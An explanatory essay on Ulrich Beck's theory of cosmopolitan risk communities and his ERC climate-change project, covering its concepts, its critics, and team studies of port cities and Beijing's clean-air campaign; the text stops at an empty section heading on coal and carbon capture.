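# Ulrich Beck's cosmopolitan risk communities and his European Research Council project on climate change

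## Beck's climate project and the ideas it started from

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist who held posts in Munich, London and Paris. He made his name with *Risk Society* (1986), a book about the dangers that industrial societies create through their own success. *Prof. Ulrich Beck †*, an obituary from MPI-MMG, a Max Planck Institute he advised, reports translations into 35 languages. In his last years Beck asked whether people in different countries who face the same global danger could become a community. He called such groups "cosmopolitan risk communities", whose members would be bound together across borders by a shared sense of the danger and joint work on it.

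Climate change was Beck's test case. In 2012 the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, awarded him an Advanced Grant to study responses to it in Europe and East Asia. He died on 1 January 2015, less than two years into the work. The project is hard to understand without four ideas from his earlier writing, partly because he used familiar words in unusual senses.

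### Four ideas

The first idea concerns the word "risk". "Risk means the anticipation of catastrophe", Beck wrote in *Living in and coping with world risk society*, a text on the website of the research institute Globernance. A flood is a catastrophe, while the risk includes the forecast of a flood and everything people do because they believe the forecast. A risk in this sense can change politics before any harm occurs, even if none ever does. Beck thought it irrelevant whether the present world is objectively safer than earlier ones, since expecting disaster is enough to make people feel they must act. He also held that without images, symbols and mass media, risks are "nothing at all". He was not denying that the danger is real, since he used "catastrophe" for the damage itself. A sociologist who adopts his definition would pay attention to the people who forecast a danger, publicise it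 or explain it away.

Beck used the term "world risk society" for a world whose politics centres on man-made dangers that cross borders and that no single state can control. His *Methodological Cosmopolitanism* (2013), the grant proposal published in the German journal *Soziologie*, described three ways such dangers defeat national institutions. They cross borders. They can take a very long time to show, as the effects of nuclear radiation do. They also make responsibility hard to assign, because so many people contribute to climate change or a financial crisis that its cause remains disputed. In a 2006 lecture, *Living in the world risk society*, Beck distinguished ecological and financial dangers, which arise as side effects, from terrorism, which is intended to cause catastrophe. Climate change is a side effect in this sense, because people who burn coal don't do so to warm the planet.

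Beck thought social scientists were badly equipped to study such a world. He accused them of "methodological nationalism", the habit of taking the nation-state as the natural unit of study. Researchers with this habit assume that nation, territory, society and culture coincide, and because they collect data country by country, they never test the assumption.

*Socio-economic data for global environmental change research* (Otto, Biewald and colleagues, 2015), a commentary in *Nature Climate Change* with Beck as its last author, compares two maps of hunger. One uses an index that relies partly on national averages, and the other uses only data from below the national level. The finer map shows hunger concentrated in particular areas. One example is the Lake Chad Basin, where Niger, Nigeria, Chad and Cameroon meet and where shrinking and uncertain water supplies threaten food production. National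 averages can hide a crisis that is concentrated in one area and crosses borders. Rivers pose the same difficulty, since at least 261 major ones run through more than one country, and 37 of those through four or more. The comparison between the maps is not perfect, because the finer one also replaces a measure of undernourishment with a measure of stunted growth in young children, but the point about averages still holds.

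Beck's alternative was "methodological cosmopolitanism", which means choosing a unit of study that includes everyone who causes or suffers from a problem, whatever their country. His reason, given in *Emancipatory catastrophism* (Beck, 2015), was that the people whose decisions heat the climate and the people who live with the results mostly belong to different countries, and often to different generations. A study limited to one country will find one group or the other and miss the relation between them.

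The last idea is Beck's distinction between cosmopolitanism and cosmopolitization. Cosmopolitanism is a moral ideal, the view that one should treat people everywhere as fellow citizens. Cosmopolitization is Beck's term for what he took to be a fact, that people's lives are already entangled with those of distant others, whether they like it or not. He told an interviewer for European Alternatives that he had earlier called this "globalization from within". Critics such as the sociologist Craig Calhoun saw cosmopolitanism as the outlook of a mobile elite. The distinction gave Beck an answer, because cosmopolitization affects people whether or not they travel or hold cosmopolitan views.

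Beck opened the proposal with an example. Somebody in the United States uses an electric toothbrush. Couples in Europe and Japan quarrel about how much they consume. Delegates at a climate conference argue over what should follow the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. Floods and droughts strike people in Australia, China, India and Bangladesh. Beck described climate change as connecting all of them in a single story about causes and blame. Generating electricity for the toothbrush may release carbon dioxide, which adds to the warming that makes some floods worse. The toothbrush's owner is therefore connected to a flooded household in Bangladesh, without having chosen to be and probably without noticing. Beck called this the "coercive inclusion" of the distant other.

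He added that even climate sceptics confirm the hold of the story by arguing against it. This is a weak spot, since a claim that counts both agreement and denial in its favour is hard to test. The physical half of the example is on firmer ground than the moral half. Emissions do reach distant people, but it takes evidence of another kind to show that the toothbrush owner feels any bond with them, or any guilt. (Beck himself was wary of moral bookkeeping at this scale. In the 2015 article the electric toothbrush comes back as a joke about environmental politics that measures everything in carbon.)

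### The proposal

Beck wanted to use climate change as a "laboratory" to rebuild social science for an age of cosmopolitization. He needed a definition that a sociologist could work with, so he defined climate change as "a scientifically determined anticipation of threats to humankind", one that combines social and natural aspects and transforms political institutions, economic interests and cultural understandings. The first half of this definition applies his concept of risk. The second half is more awkward because it assumes that the expectation of a warmer world transforms institutions, which is one of the things the project was supposed to find out.

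He divided the work into two packages. The first held three case studies, each spanning Europe and East Asia:

- **Greening world cities.** How do large cities take part in networks for sustainability, and do they become settings in which people organise their sense of climate risk and act on it? Beck had in mind cities that use their trade links and cultural ties to develop low-carbon ways of life.
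- **Low-carbon innovation networks.** Scientists, entrepreneurs and ideas in clean technology move between countries. What would show that a "cosmopolitan" system of innovation was emerging from this movement, and how does it sit with the competition between the nations and firms involved?
- **Mediating global risks.** Climate risks are mostly invisible to the naked eye, so people know of them through experts and the mass media. When do people in different countries come to perceive them in the same way, and under what conditions do they begin to think of themselves as part of a wider region?

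Anders Blok, a sociologist at the University of Copenhagen, led the study of cities. In the university's *Project* (2013), a notice about the grant, he hypothesized that large world cities are a central arena for developing and spreading ambitious climate policy, in some ways more central than the nation-state. His hypothesis was more precise than Beck's, and research could show it to be false. The notice gave Copenhagen, Rotterdam, Beijing and Seoul as examples of cities he might study through documents, interviews and fieldwork.

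The second package was theoretical. Beck planned to move back and forth between the case studies and his concepts, using each to revise the other. His questions included how cosmopolitization collides with a return to nationalism, what happens to authority and sovereignty, and whether the process is unavoidable or irreversible. These are open questions, and he expected conflict as well as solidarity. But he also described the aim as "validating" the cosmopolitan turn, and he did not say in the published proposal what result would count against it.

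Beck also chose the regions to counter the tendency of European theorists to treat Europe's history as everyone's future. He assumed that world risk society differs from place to place because countries had modernised by different routes and at different speeds, and he meant to test this through the comparison with East Asia. His planned methods were the analysis of policy documents and media, existing and new surveys, interviews with elites and ordinary people, and ethnographic observation. The teams were to coordinate their data collection throughout so that results from the two regions would be comparable.

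The core team was small for such a programme. Besides Beck, it had three postdoctoral researchers (Blok, Sabine Selchow from the London School of Economics and Joy Yueyue Zhang from Paris), two doctoral students and an administrator. Much of the regional knowledge was to come from seven visiting fellows. Kyung-Sup Chang and Sang-Jin Han of Seoul, Munenori Suzuki of Tokyo and Yunxiang Yan of Los Angeles would cover East Asia, chiefly in comparison with Europe. Yishai Blank of Tel Aviv would contribute expertise on international law and how it affects cities, David Tyfield of Lancaster on innovation, and Daniel Levy of Stony Brook on how societies construct their risks. Beck also planned six workshops. Two were on the theory and the practice of methodological cosmopolitanism, two were on cities (one of them about international law), one was a dialogue with climate scientists, and the last was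 to present results.

### The Paris chair

In addition to the grant, Beck held a chair called "Cosmopolitan risk communities" at the Fondation Maison des Sciences de l'Homme (FMSH), a Paris research foundation where he was professor from 2011. According to FMSH's *Cosmopolitan risk communities*, he asked there how far climate change will shift power and inequality around the world, possibly leading to violent conflict, and how far it will open the way to communities between people who live far apart, geographically and socially. LMU Munich's *Methodological Cosmopolitanism*, his home university's archive page on the ERC project, lists nearly the same questions, so the two projects overlapped heavily.

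The chair added a plan for a "cosmopolitan database". Beck imagined a map of the people and organisations active on climate change, kept up to date and showing what they do, how they understand themselves, and how their local and global activities connect. Other researchers could then have started from these links instead of national statistics. Fieldwork would follow in cities such as Paris, London, Copenhagen, Osaka, Seoul and Shanghai, with three subjects in each: the staging of global risk in world cinema, inequality and power at climate summits, and the formation of climate communities.

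Beck also wanted to show that climate change was breaking down four distinctions on which modern thought relies: us and others, nature and society, global and local, present and future. The flood in Bangladesh is an example. It is a natural event to which human emissions may have contributed, so nature and society are no longer clearly separate. Its causes are global, but its damage is local. A forecast of the next flood affects decisions people make now, and the victims have a claim on strangers who had never counted them among "us". Beck also planned a 50-page report for the general public, titled "Greening of Societies", in several languages.

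### Money, dates and results

*Soziologie* and the University of Copenhagen both put the ERC grant at about 2.5 million euros. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, lists an EU contribution of 1,047,264 euros, all of it to the university in Munich. Neither the journal nor the database explains the difference. The Bavarian science ministry's *Zehn europäische „Advanced Grants“ für Spitzenforscher an bayerischen Universitäten* (2013) gave 2.5 million euros over five years as the most an Advanced Grant holder could receive.

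Sources also disagree on the project's dates. The Copenhagen notice of March 2013 gives 2013 to 2017, while *COSMO-CLIMATE*, a copy of the EU's project data on a private website, gives 1 February 2013 to 31 January 2016. Beck led it for 23 months. After his death the joint project became separate international collaborations, according to *進擊的世界風險社會挑戰*, a memorial article from Taiwan by 周 and 徐 (2016). Taiwan had been one of the partner regions, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Europe and South America.

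The theoretical package got furthest. In July 2014 Beck gave a public lecture in Seoul, and *Current Sociology* published a revised version in January 2015 as the opening of a debate. In it he proposed "emancipatory catastrophism", the thesis that expecting a global catastrophe can produce new shared norms as a side effect. LMU Munich's list of the project's publications, *Ulrich Beck ERC Advanced Grant ‘Methodological Cosmopolitanism’*, includes six replies and an answer by Beck. The respondents went well beyond climate policy to discuss transport disasters, marriage across borders and disputes over lithium in South America. Beck's main evidence in the lead article came from scholarship on Hurricane Katrina, which struck Louisiana in 2005, rather than from any of the three planned case studies.

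The *Nature Climate Change* commentary appeared later in 2015, with a dedication to Beck's memory. It comes closest to the planned database, though it is a call for data, not a collection. Otto and colleagues asked for common methods, free public access and figures tied to map coordinates. They suggested that national statistical offices report data to the United Nations for grid cells of half a degree, about 55 kilometres across at the Equator. Staff at international organisations told them that this would take more data scientists and, in poorer countries, much better local data collection. Such data would help researchers study differences within a country. Otto and colleagues also argued for "cosmopolitan data" on how global, national and local matters depend on one another, but their practical proposals offer little on these connections, which Beck's map of actors would have covered.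 The Munich list contains neither a cosmopolitan database nor a "Greening of Societies" report.

Beck was still working on the project's largest output, *The Metamorphosis of the World* (2016), when he died. It was to be the first volume of a trilogy and the first book he wrote alone in English. In a 2018 review article of the same title, Mythen recounts that Beck had a heart attack while discussing the book with his wife, the sociologist Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, on a walk in Munich. Beck-Gernsheim, John Thompson and Albert Gröber filled the gaps in the manuscript, in consultation with Selchow, Blok and others close to Beck. Mythen found that the book's unfinished state was most obvious in the third and last part, a single chapter on the generations that grow up with global risk.

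Team members did publish on the case studies. The Munich list includes a 2016 article by Blok and Robin Tschötschel on climate policy in European and East Asian port cities, one by Tyfield on low-carbon China from the same year, and a 2014 book on the global public sphere by the media scholar Ingrid Volkmer. The official account of the grant, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, instead restates Beck's late theory. It recommends that sociologists ask not only what people can do against climate change but also what climate change does to people and to the social and political order. Four of its five paragraphs appear twice, word for word, and it reports no findings from the cities, the innovation networks or the media.

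## How a shared danger is supposed to create a community across borders

In *Cosmopolitan communities of climate risk*, Beck and three researchers on his project asked how and where people were imagining and realising new communities of climate risk, and sketched some case studies from Europe and East Asia (Beck, Blok and colleagues, 2013). They wrote only of the "possible emergence" of such communities, leaving open whether any existed.

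The word "imagining" alludes to *Imagined Communities* (1983), Benedict Anderson's book on the rise of nations. Beck explained the borrowing in *Living in and Coping with World Risk Society*, a lecture he gave in Moscow in June 2012. Most members of a nation never meet, but on Beck's reading of Anderson, they feel they belong together because they know that distant others are living through similar events. Levy (2017), in *Risk and the cosmopolitanization of solidarities*, stresses the printed press's role in this. Beck thought awareness of a global danger might have the same effect on people in different countries.

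### What counts as a cosmopolitan risk community

The members of a cosmopolitan risk community live in different countries, share a sense of a global danger and work together on it, but they don't need to share a way of life. In the Moscow lecture, Beck said that community would no longer rest on shared values alone, since a common account of what causes a threat and who is responsible could also connect people. Members don't need to get along either, as Levy quotes a passage from Beck's last book in which "community" explicitly includes clashes and conflicts.

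People in Rotterdam and Shanghai who face a rising sea are an exposed population, even if they have never heard of each other or of sea-level rise. If their governments signed a treaty on coastal defence, they would form an alliance of states, which governments can enter out of self-interest while their citizens feel nothing. A social class consists of people with similar property, income or work, whereas a risk community could include both a port's owner and its dockers. A nation typically has a territory, a state and schools that teach children to see themselves as members. A risk community has none of these, and people who join it keep their nationality. Beck expected the new ties to transform national communities rather than replace them.

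In his 2015 article, Beck also used "community of risk" in a different sense, for the unit of study that methodological cosmopolitanism requires. An oil executive and a farmer whose land has dried out belong to the same community in this sense, even if neither knows that the other exists. Researchers can define such a community without fieldwork, but they need fieldwork to find out whether its members have formed any bond.

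The two meanings are easiest to confuse in Beck's most confident claims. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), he wrote that global risks generate a "compulsory cosmopolitanism", a "glue" for people who otherwise differ. Zhang's *Cosmopolitan risk community and China's climate governance* reports that one of Beck's 2013 co-authors later found a "blind spot" in this theory of belonging. People may have no choice about being entangled with each other, but they can still refuse to cooperate.

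### The argument in outline

Beck never wrote his argument out step by step. Pieced together from his lectures and papers, it runs roughly like this:

1. A danger such as climate change crosses borders, though it harms people unequally.
2. Mass media and images make the danger perceptible to people who cannot see it for themselves.
3. People who expect a catastrophe respond with denial, with fatalism or with an attempt at a new beginning.
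4. Some of them come to feel for strangers in other countries.
5. By working together in local and transnational networks, they turn this feeling into lasting bonds.
6. These bonds change how institutions govern people.

### Unequal danger

In *Risk Society*, Beck wrote that hunger is hierarchical and smog is democratic. But a family with money can move to cleaner air or higher ground. The British sociologist Gabe Mythen argued in 2005 that risk reinforces class divisions, and Dean Curran argued in 2013 that differences in wealth will matter even more as societies produce more risk. If rich and poor people have such different means of coping with the same flood, it is hard to see why they would think of themselves as one community.

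Beck (2013) replied to Curran in *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community*, a paper for a workshop at his Paris chair. He called Curran's work an important step and agreed that inequality was becoming more extreme, but objected that class was "too soft a category" to describe it, because sociologists of class mostly look inside one country. After the financial crisis of 2008, states took over the risks of large banks and made pensioners pay for them through austerity, while debtor and creditor countries fought over the rest. Beck did not think anyone could describe this as a conflict between classes in a single society. He also counted passports, along with income and education, among the things that decide a person's chances in life.

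Mythen and Walklate (2016) recall in *Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis* that Beck would say yes both when asked whether risk had replaced class and when asked whether poorer people were more exposed to it. Giving both answers amused him and infuriated his opponents.

The reply to Curran raises a problem for Beck's idea of community. If climate change makes inequality between countries more extreme, those who benefit from emissions and those who suffer from them have opposed interests, so the beneficiaries have a reason to stay out of any community. In the Moscow lecture Beck answered with an appeal to self-interest, which he called "cosmopolitical realpolitik". He argued that no state can deal with a global danger alone, so each has reason to include the legitimate interests of others when it works out its own. He summed this up as "cooperate or fail". This may well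 explain why governments sign treaties, but it does not explain how a community forms, because a government can reason this way without its citizens feeling any tie to foreigners.

### Images, fear and sympathy

Beck's account of how shared danger ties people together across borders begins with the media. Kevin Robins, who studied television coverage of the Gulf War, found that it gave viewers the sensation of distant suffering without any responsibility for it. In the 2009 article Beck called this "correct and incorrect at the same time". He thought a staged shock shrinks distances and challenges viewers to take an ethical position. Robins could accept that and still point out that many viewers ignore the challenge.

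Levy calls the research on audiences somewhat inconclusive, since pictures of distant suffering drew significant attention in some studies and produced "compassion fatigue" in others. People also interpret the same pictures through national politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Germany shut its older reactors and decided to give up nuclear power. In France, which depended heavily on nuclear power, environmental activism remained largely confined to the Greens and similar groups. Levy adds that journalists favour spectacular environmental dangers over chronic ones, which is awkward for a theory whose main example is climate change. He also thinks Beck underestimated how often national media respond to a risk by uniting against outsiders, as much coverage of immigration does.

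Even people who take a danger seriously may do nothing about it. Beck compared fatalists to passengers in a "Titanic society", who believe it is too late to change course. He thought that people in a risk society still believe they can avoid the disaster. He took the phrase "new beginnings" from the philosopher Hannah Arendt and said that a new beginning requires knowledge, vision and action. He also told his team to study denial and fatalism as strategies in their own right. He did not explain why one group despairs and another organises.

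Beck's three responses do not cover the wish for a technical fix. Asayama's *Catastrophism toward opening up or closing down* (2014), a reply printed with Beck's 2015 article, contrasts Beck's hopeful thesis with "apocalyptic catastrophism", a dystopian picture of the future climate that feeds the idea of fixing it through geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Someone who wants such a fix neither denies the danger nor despairs, and may still leave politics as it is. Beck disliked this outcome too, though that does not make it less likely. In the 2015 article he rejected the choice between progress and apocalypse and criticised attempts to treat climate change as a technical matter.

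Beck was least sure about empathy, writing in the Paris paper, "I am not sure at all what cosmopolitan empathy does include". He said it required at least a public, pictures or art, and a language that bridges distance and national differences. Viewers would also have to recognise that a victim's face could have been their own. He asked how an image could bring this about but did not answer.

### Joint work

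Beck stated most clearly in the Paris paper that awareness alone does not create a community. Following the sociologist Fuyuki Kurasawa, he called media coverage of climate risks "necessary but not sufficient", and he wrote in a heading that empathy is not enough either. People also have to do "work" together. Beck and Kurasawa used this word for the public argument and political struggle through which people in different countries take on commitments to each other.

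Beck described how this might happen in cities. A group of activists works in its own city, whose history and conditions it knows. It wins allies among local institutions and businesses, then nationally, and joins networks that link it to other large cities. Over time the city's inhabitants and officials begin to see their city as "green", and this self-image involves them with people elsewhere who are trying to do the same. Beck thought a "thick" risk community could form only if the local groups built such coalitions.

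Kurasawa had questioned the assumption that global solidarity requires a single culture. Beck agreed that lasting ties depend on respect for cultural difference, but added that this respect must not hide inequalities of wealth. He concluded that United Nations climate conferences, such as the one in Doha in late 2012, were "becoming useless" because delegates looked for universally binding norms and neglected what people were doing in cities and countries.

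This is the most convincing part of the argument, but it means that the shared danger explains less. Many cities face climate change, and if only some develop strong ties abroad, the difference must lie in how people organise, who their allies are and what resources they have. A shared danger may give people a reason to work together without ensuring that they do. Beck was also cautious about what a study of such work might demonstrate, qualifying his claim with "could – I say could!"

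### Emancipatory catastrophism and Hurricane Katrina

By 2014 Beck was more hopeful. In his thesis of emancipatory catastrophism, danger produces new norms in three steps. First, the expectation of a global catastrophe violates unwritten norms about human existence that people hold sacred. This causes an "anthropological shock", in which many people feel that something horrendous has marked them permanently and changed their future. Finally, in a "social catharsis", people reflect on the shock, connect things they had kept apart and arrive at a new idea of what is just.

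Beck's worked example was Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The flood devastated New Orleans very unevenly, and Black residents suffered disproportionately. Researchers had already documented that some groups were more vulnerable to floods than others. But according to Beck, activists and scholars concerned with environmental justice (the fair distribution of environmental harm) did not treat flooding as one of their subjects until after Katrina. Previously separate discussions of ecological dangers and of the history of American racism then came together. His main example of this was a 2007 article by Quincy Thomas Stewart and Rashawn Ray, who wrote of a "race flood" in which racial classification had penetrated American institutions much as the water had penetrated people's homes.

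Beck insisted that none of this followed automatically from the storm. "Carrier groups" had to do the "cultural work" of explaining what the threat was, who the victims were, how others were related to them and who was responsible. This fits the Paris paper well, but it fits less well with another passage of the 2015 article, where Beck says that the "metamorphosis" of the world, the larger change that includes catharsis, is not affected by power, agency or ideology. Perhaps he meant that people act deliberately but nobody plans the overall result, though he did not say so.

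The example shows a verifiable change in how scholars and activists, mostly American, framed floods, but not yet a bond between people in different countries. To show that ideas of justice were spreading around the world, Beck quoted the geographer Gordon Walker's list of places where researchers had applied environmental justice, including South Africa, Taiwan, Sweden and Britain. The list cannot show that Katrina spread the idea, because the South African study (2003) and the British one (2004) predate the hurricane, and several of the others concern subjects such as nuclear waste and air pollution. Beck also quoted Sang-Jin Han, who thought that East Asia differed significantly because its societies had still not come to terms with past violence and nationalism.

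A second difficulty is that Katrina was a catastrophe rather than a risk, by Beck's own distinction. At most, the example supports the claim that people who have lived through or witnessed a disaster think differently about the next one. Beck's thesis is the stronger claim that expecting a disaster is enough.

Mythen and Walklate applied the idea to the war in Syria and found mixed results. In 2015 a photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian boy, appeared in news media around the world. Crowds at German railway stations welcomed refugees, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, agreed under pressure to take 20,000 Syrians over five years. On 13 November terrorists killed 130 people in Paris. Reports that attackers had entered Europe along the refugees' route, and a Syrian passport found near one of the bodies, led to speculation that they were Syrian migrants. This was untrue, but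 several European governments tightened their borders. Within a few months of the photograph widening people's sympathies, the attacks had narrowed them. Mythen and Walklate still saw signs of anthropological shock and moral outrage that might yet lead to something better, but not of a widespread catharsis.

Levy (2016), in *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism*, wanted to drop the word "emancipatory" because it implies steady progress towards a good outcome, and Beck had set out to replace theories that assume such progress. Levy proposed "cosmopolitan catastrophism" instead, and he added changing ideas of the future to Beck's three steps. Nation-states once offered their citizens a story of progress. Levy argued that as people lose faith in it, catastrophes become central to how they picture the future, and many groups compete to say what the future holds.

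Levy's best evidence comes from his earlier work with Natan Sznaider on how memories of the Holocaust spread around the world from the early 1980s and contributed to human rights norms and institutions in the 1990s. In that case a catastrophe did help to produce norms that cross borders, but decades later and with the help of law and institutions. Levy left it to empirical research to establish whether and where such shocks change anything. His version is more plausible than Beck's because it allows for a return to nationalism, but it also predicts less, since both solidarity and a nationalist backlash are compatible with it.

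### From bonds to government

Beck wanted these bonds to lead to a "cosmopolitan law of risk", which he proposed in the 2009 article. Under it, people harmed by decisions made in another country would have a say in those decisions. This would end organised irresponsibility, in which those who decide on a risk need not answer to those who bear it. Beck admitted that this would take a radical reconstruction of national and international law, but he did not explain how a network of activists or cities could bring that about.

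By Beck's own account, however, the euro crisis left Europeans more divided, even though they had a shared danger, intense media coverage and common institutions. In the Moscow lecture he described how the expected collapse of the euro had changed European politics before any collapse, as his theory of risk would suggest. Power moved to the creditor countries, above all Germany. Debtor countries had to submit to their terms, and governments bypassed parliaments. Beck saw openings for reform, such as a banking union and a directly elected president of the EU. But he also saw the possibility that a state of emergency could become normal, which he named after Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who theorised emergency power. He conceded that little was known about how this possibility mixes with the cooperative alternative.

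### Whether the theory can be tested

Beck's argument allows for solidarity, backlash and emergency rule, so it needs some way to say when to expect each. Jong (2022), in *World Risk Society and Constructing Cosmopolitan Realities*, criticises Beck for giving researchers no precise guidelines or methodological toolbox, a criticism he takes from Sabine Selchow, a member of Beck's own team. Jong also thinks that Beck put empirical research first in principle but then imposed general categories on the world in advance. In Beck's defence, some of his claims are easy enough to check, such as the claim that scholars began to write about floods as a matter of justice after 2005, but his claims about a metamorphosis of the whole world are harder to check.

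In the Paris paper, Beck quoted at length a related objection from a manuscript he had reviewed on cities and hazardous waste. The manuscript argued that he treated risks and people's definitions of risks as the same thing, which left ecology out of a theory about ecological threats. It recommended that sociologists study hazards, meaning the toxins, floods and contaminated soils that actually cause harm. Hazards exist at a particular time and place, so researchers can measure them in ways they cannot measure an expectation.

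Beck called the objection important and conceded that the more his project concentrated on the media, the more it was in danger of ignoring the physical side of risk. But he didn't accept that researchers should study the hazard alone. "Nature is not in itself catastrophic", he wrote. How much damage a storm does depends on people's means of coping with it, which depend in turn on power and often on a colonial past.

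The concession makes the argument easier to test. Researchers could separately measure the hazard, the inhabitants' vulnerability and their fears, then compare cities that face similar floods. They could see whether lasting ties abroad develop where people are most afraid, where news coverage is heaviest, or where local groups have found allies in business and government. The Paris paper implies that local alliances are what matters. If such ties were just as common in cities without local coalitions, Beck would have been wrong about the importance of joint work.

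## What the studies of cities, clean air and low-carbon technology found

Anders Blok, Joy Yueyue Zhang and David Tyfield, who wrote the 2013 article on communities of climate risk with Beck, each studied a setting where such a community might be forming. Blok compared port cities, Zhang followed a campaign for clean air in China, and Tyfield examined Chinese work on low-carbon technology. Their choice of regions, Europe and East Asia, made the test fairly easy. In *Doing Methodological Cosmopolitanism in a Mobile World*, Tyfield and Blok acknowledge that Europe and the Middle East would have been a more challenging case.

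### Port cities

Blok and Tschötschel (2016), in *World port cities as cosmopolitan risk community*, asked whether large port cities in Europe and East Asia had come to imagine the risks and opportunities of climate change in the same way, and whether their policies reflected this. They mapped the climate policy measures, or "experiments", that 16 cities were trying out, and compared when the cities acted, how much they did, which problems they put first and how they governed (for example, by regulating others or forming partnerships with them). They found "substantial similarities" across the two regions and concluded that a new "urban–cosmopolitan realism" was changing city politics.

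The ports in this supposed community include Rotterdam, Hamburg, Copenhagen, Hong Kong, Singapore and Yokohama. Tyfield and Blok say that these cities share a risk of flooding and an opportunity to lead on green solutions, and that their example puts pressure on less prominent cities to cooperate and compete. This argument resembles Beck's appeal to self-interest more than his account of empathy.

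Similar policies can have causes other than a sense of community. Blok and Tschötschel themselves argue that networks of local governments, international organisations, multinational insurers and campaign groups shape and spread the shared picture of risk. If an insurer is concerned about flooding in both Rotterdam and Yokohama, the two cities may build similar defences without anyone in either caring about the other. Cox, Taylor and colleagues, who edited a journal issue on how cities adapt to climate change, treat finance and risk rating as central influences on what cities do.

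City networks also encourage imitation directly. C40, a network of large cities, began in 2005 when representatives of 18 cities met in London, and it now has almost 100 members. In the network's anniversary history, C40 (2026), its director, Mark Watts, describes the basic principle as cities copying and adapting good things they see elsewhere. From 2006 the Clinton Climate Initiative helped hire advisers who spread ideas among the members, and Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Danish foundation Realdania have since provided long-term funding. Members must now have a climate plan consistent with the 2015 Paris Agreement. The advisers and the copying could explain the policies in the port study, but this rule came too late to do so.

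Still, networks are partly compatible with Beck's explanation, because he thought joint work was part of what makes a community, and officials who exchange plans for flood barriers are working together. The port study offers much less evidence about the other part, a shared sense of danger among the cities' residents. Tyfield and Blok concede that elites with limited accountability to the public tend to shape urban climate policy. They also found that Hong Kong kept its climate measures narrowly technical, while Seoul was involving more of its citizens.

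The design also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the group of port cities and called it a community themselves. In 2014 Beck's team also promoted the idea of urban risk communities to people who study such cities, at a meeting on Asian megacities in Seoul. Tyfield and Blok describe "casting" the port cities as an emerging community as their main tool for making new connections between cities. They think researchers should help to create ties across borders as well as record them, which is a defensible view of social science. A comparison with inland cities, or with ports outside the networks, would show whether sharing a coastline makes any difference.

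Lot, Goyal and Hoppe (2025), in *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?*, made a comparison of this kind for C40, using data from 2002 to 2018 on 795 cities in OECD countries, 43 of them C40 members. They compared the change in carbon dioxide emissions in each city that joined with the change in cities that never joined or had not yet joined. They accounted for income, population, weather and each city's existing trend, and used independent estimates of emissions because cities' own reports can be unreliable. They found no statistically significant relationship between membership and emissions. Their case studies of Bogotá and Copenhagen found that C40 helped to raise or maintain the cities' ambitions but had little influence on planning and implementation.

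C40 reports that three-quarters of its members are cutting emissions faster than their countries. Both findings can be true, since large cities might do this whether or not they join a network. The OECD sample leaves out Hong Kong, Singapore and mainland China. The study also measures emissions rather than ties between people, so a community could exist and achieve little. Even so, the study weakens the step in Beck's argument from bonds to government. City networks also reach the two regions very unevenly. The Global Covenant of Mayors (2025) counted 13,830 member cities and local governments, only 85 of them in East Asia.

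Blok's later claims are more guarded. In *The politics of urban climate risks* (2018), Blok wrote that a shared picture of future sea-level rise "may help spur" collective action and solidarity. *Climate riskscapes in world port cities* (2020) compares how people present climate risks on the waterfronts of Hong Kong, Rotterdam, Yokohama and Copenhagen. It defends Beck's approach but tempers its conclusions with Beck's other theme, that societies modernise in different ways.

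### Clean air in China

Unlike the port study, Zhang's study describes a case in which ordinary people took part. American athletes arrived in Beijing for the 2008 Olympics wearing masks against the smog. Zhang recounts that many Chinese people felt humiliated, saw the masks as Western arrogance, and regarded air quality as something only the government could deal with.

Within a few years the public mood had changed. The US embassy in Beijing had begun to publish its own readings of PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that can travel deep into the lungs. When the Chinese government called this illegal and disrespectful of national sovereignty, the public sided with the foreign critics. Chinese environmental groups then asked people in Beijing to measure the pollution themselves with handheld devices. Sina, a large web portal, helped publish the volunteers' readings for a month.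 The campaign spread to other cities under the name "I Monitor the Air for My Country", and Zhang credits it with pushing the authorities to introduce stricter controls sooner.

Zhang called the people involved an "imagined community of respiration", after Benedict Anderson's account of nations. Chinese residents, foreigners living in China, the embassy and the Chinese government were all concerned with breathing healthy air. At first sight, this is what Beck predicted.

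The activists' reasons were more practical. At the time of Zhang's fieldwork, the government was considering a ban on private monitoring. A member of one group told Zhang it was good that the Americans were measuring too, because they could keep publishing if the Chinese groups had to stop. The US State Department described the readings as a service for American citizens. Neither side expressed much fellow feeling. The activists chose the words "for my country" carefully, to win over the public and local officials, but most of them also sincerely wanted the government to do its job better rather than to replace it.

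Zhang concluded that Beck had taken belonging for granted. Beck thought that people in an entangled world move from "either/or" to "both/and", so that someone can belong to a nation and a wider community at once. Zhang argued that "neither/nor" described the activists equally well, because more and more of them had given up blanket faith in national and transnational alliances. Some Chinese climate sceptics showed the same attitude. They accepted the science but distrusted the climate plans of Western governments and of their own. Their best example was the solar industry, which exported panels to Europe and the United States and left toxic waste in Chinese villages.

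Zhang's alternative starts from "social voids", places where several groups face a problem that existing laws and institutions do not cover. The lack of reliable public figures on Beijing's air is one example. Most people near such a gap may do nothing. A community forms when people from different groups come together to fill it, bringing the skills, contacts and loyalties they already have. Old boundaries between groups can even help. Staff of international environmental organisations, for example, told Zhang they were "only too happy" for local governments to take over their projects and the credit, because this left them free to move on. On this account, cosmopolitan belonging is new in that people are free to use several memberships without putting any one first.

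This account improves on Beck's because it explains more about why a shared danger produces joint work in one place and not in another. But it also makes the community harder to tell apart from a temporary alliance. If people can switch sides when it suits their cause, an outsider may not be able to tell whether they feel bound to each other at all. Zhang accepts that such communities come and go, and does not claim that the Chinese experience is representative.

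Zhang also concedes that fighting smog is technically different from fighting climate change, though people in China treated the two together because the country relied on coal. The difference matters a good deal for Beck's argument because smog immediately harms the people who breathe it, so a Beijing resident can demand clean air without thinking about anyone in Bangladesh. In Beck's terms, smog is closer to a present harm than to an anticipated catastrophe. The remedies can also differ, since a filter on a coal plant can remove most of the particles but leave the carbon dioxide.

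### Coal and carbon capture

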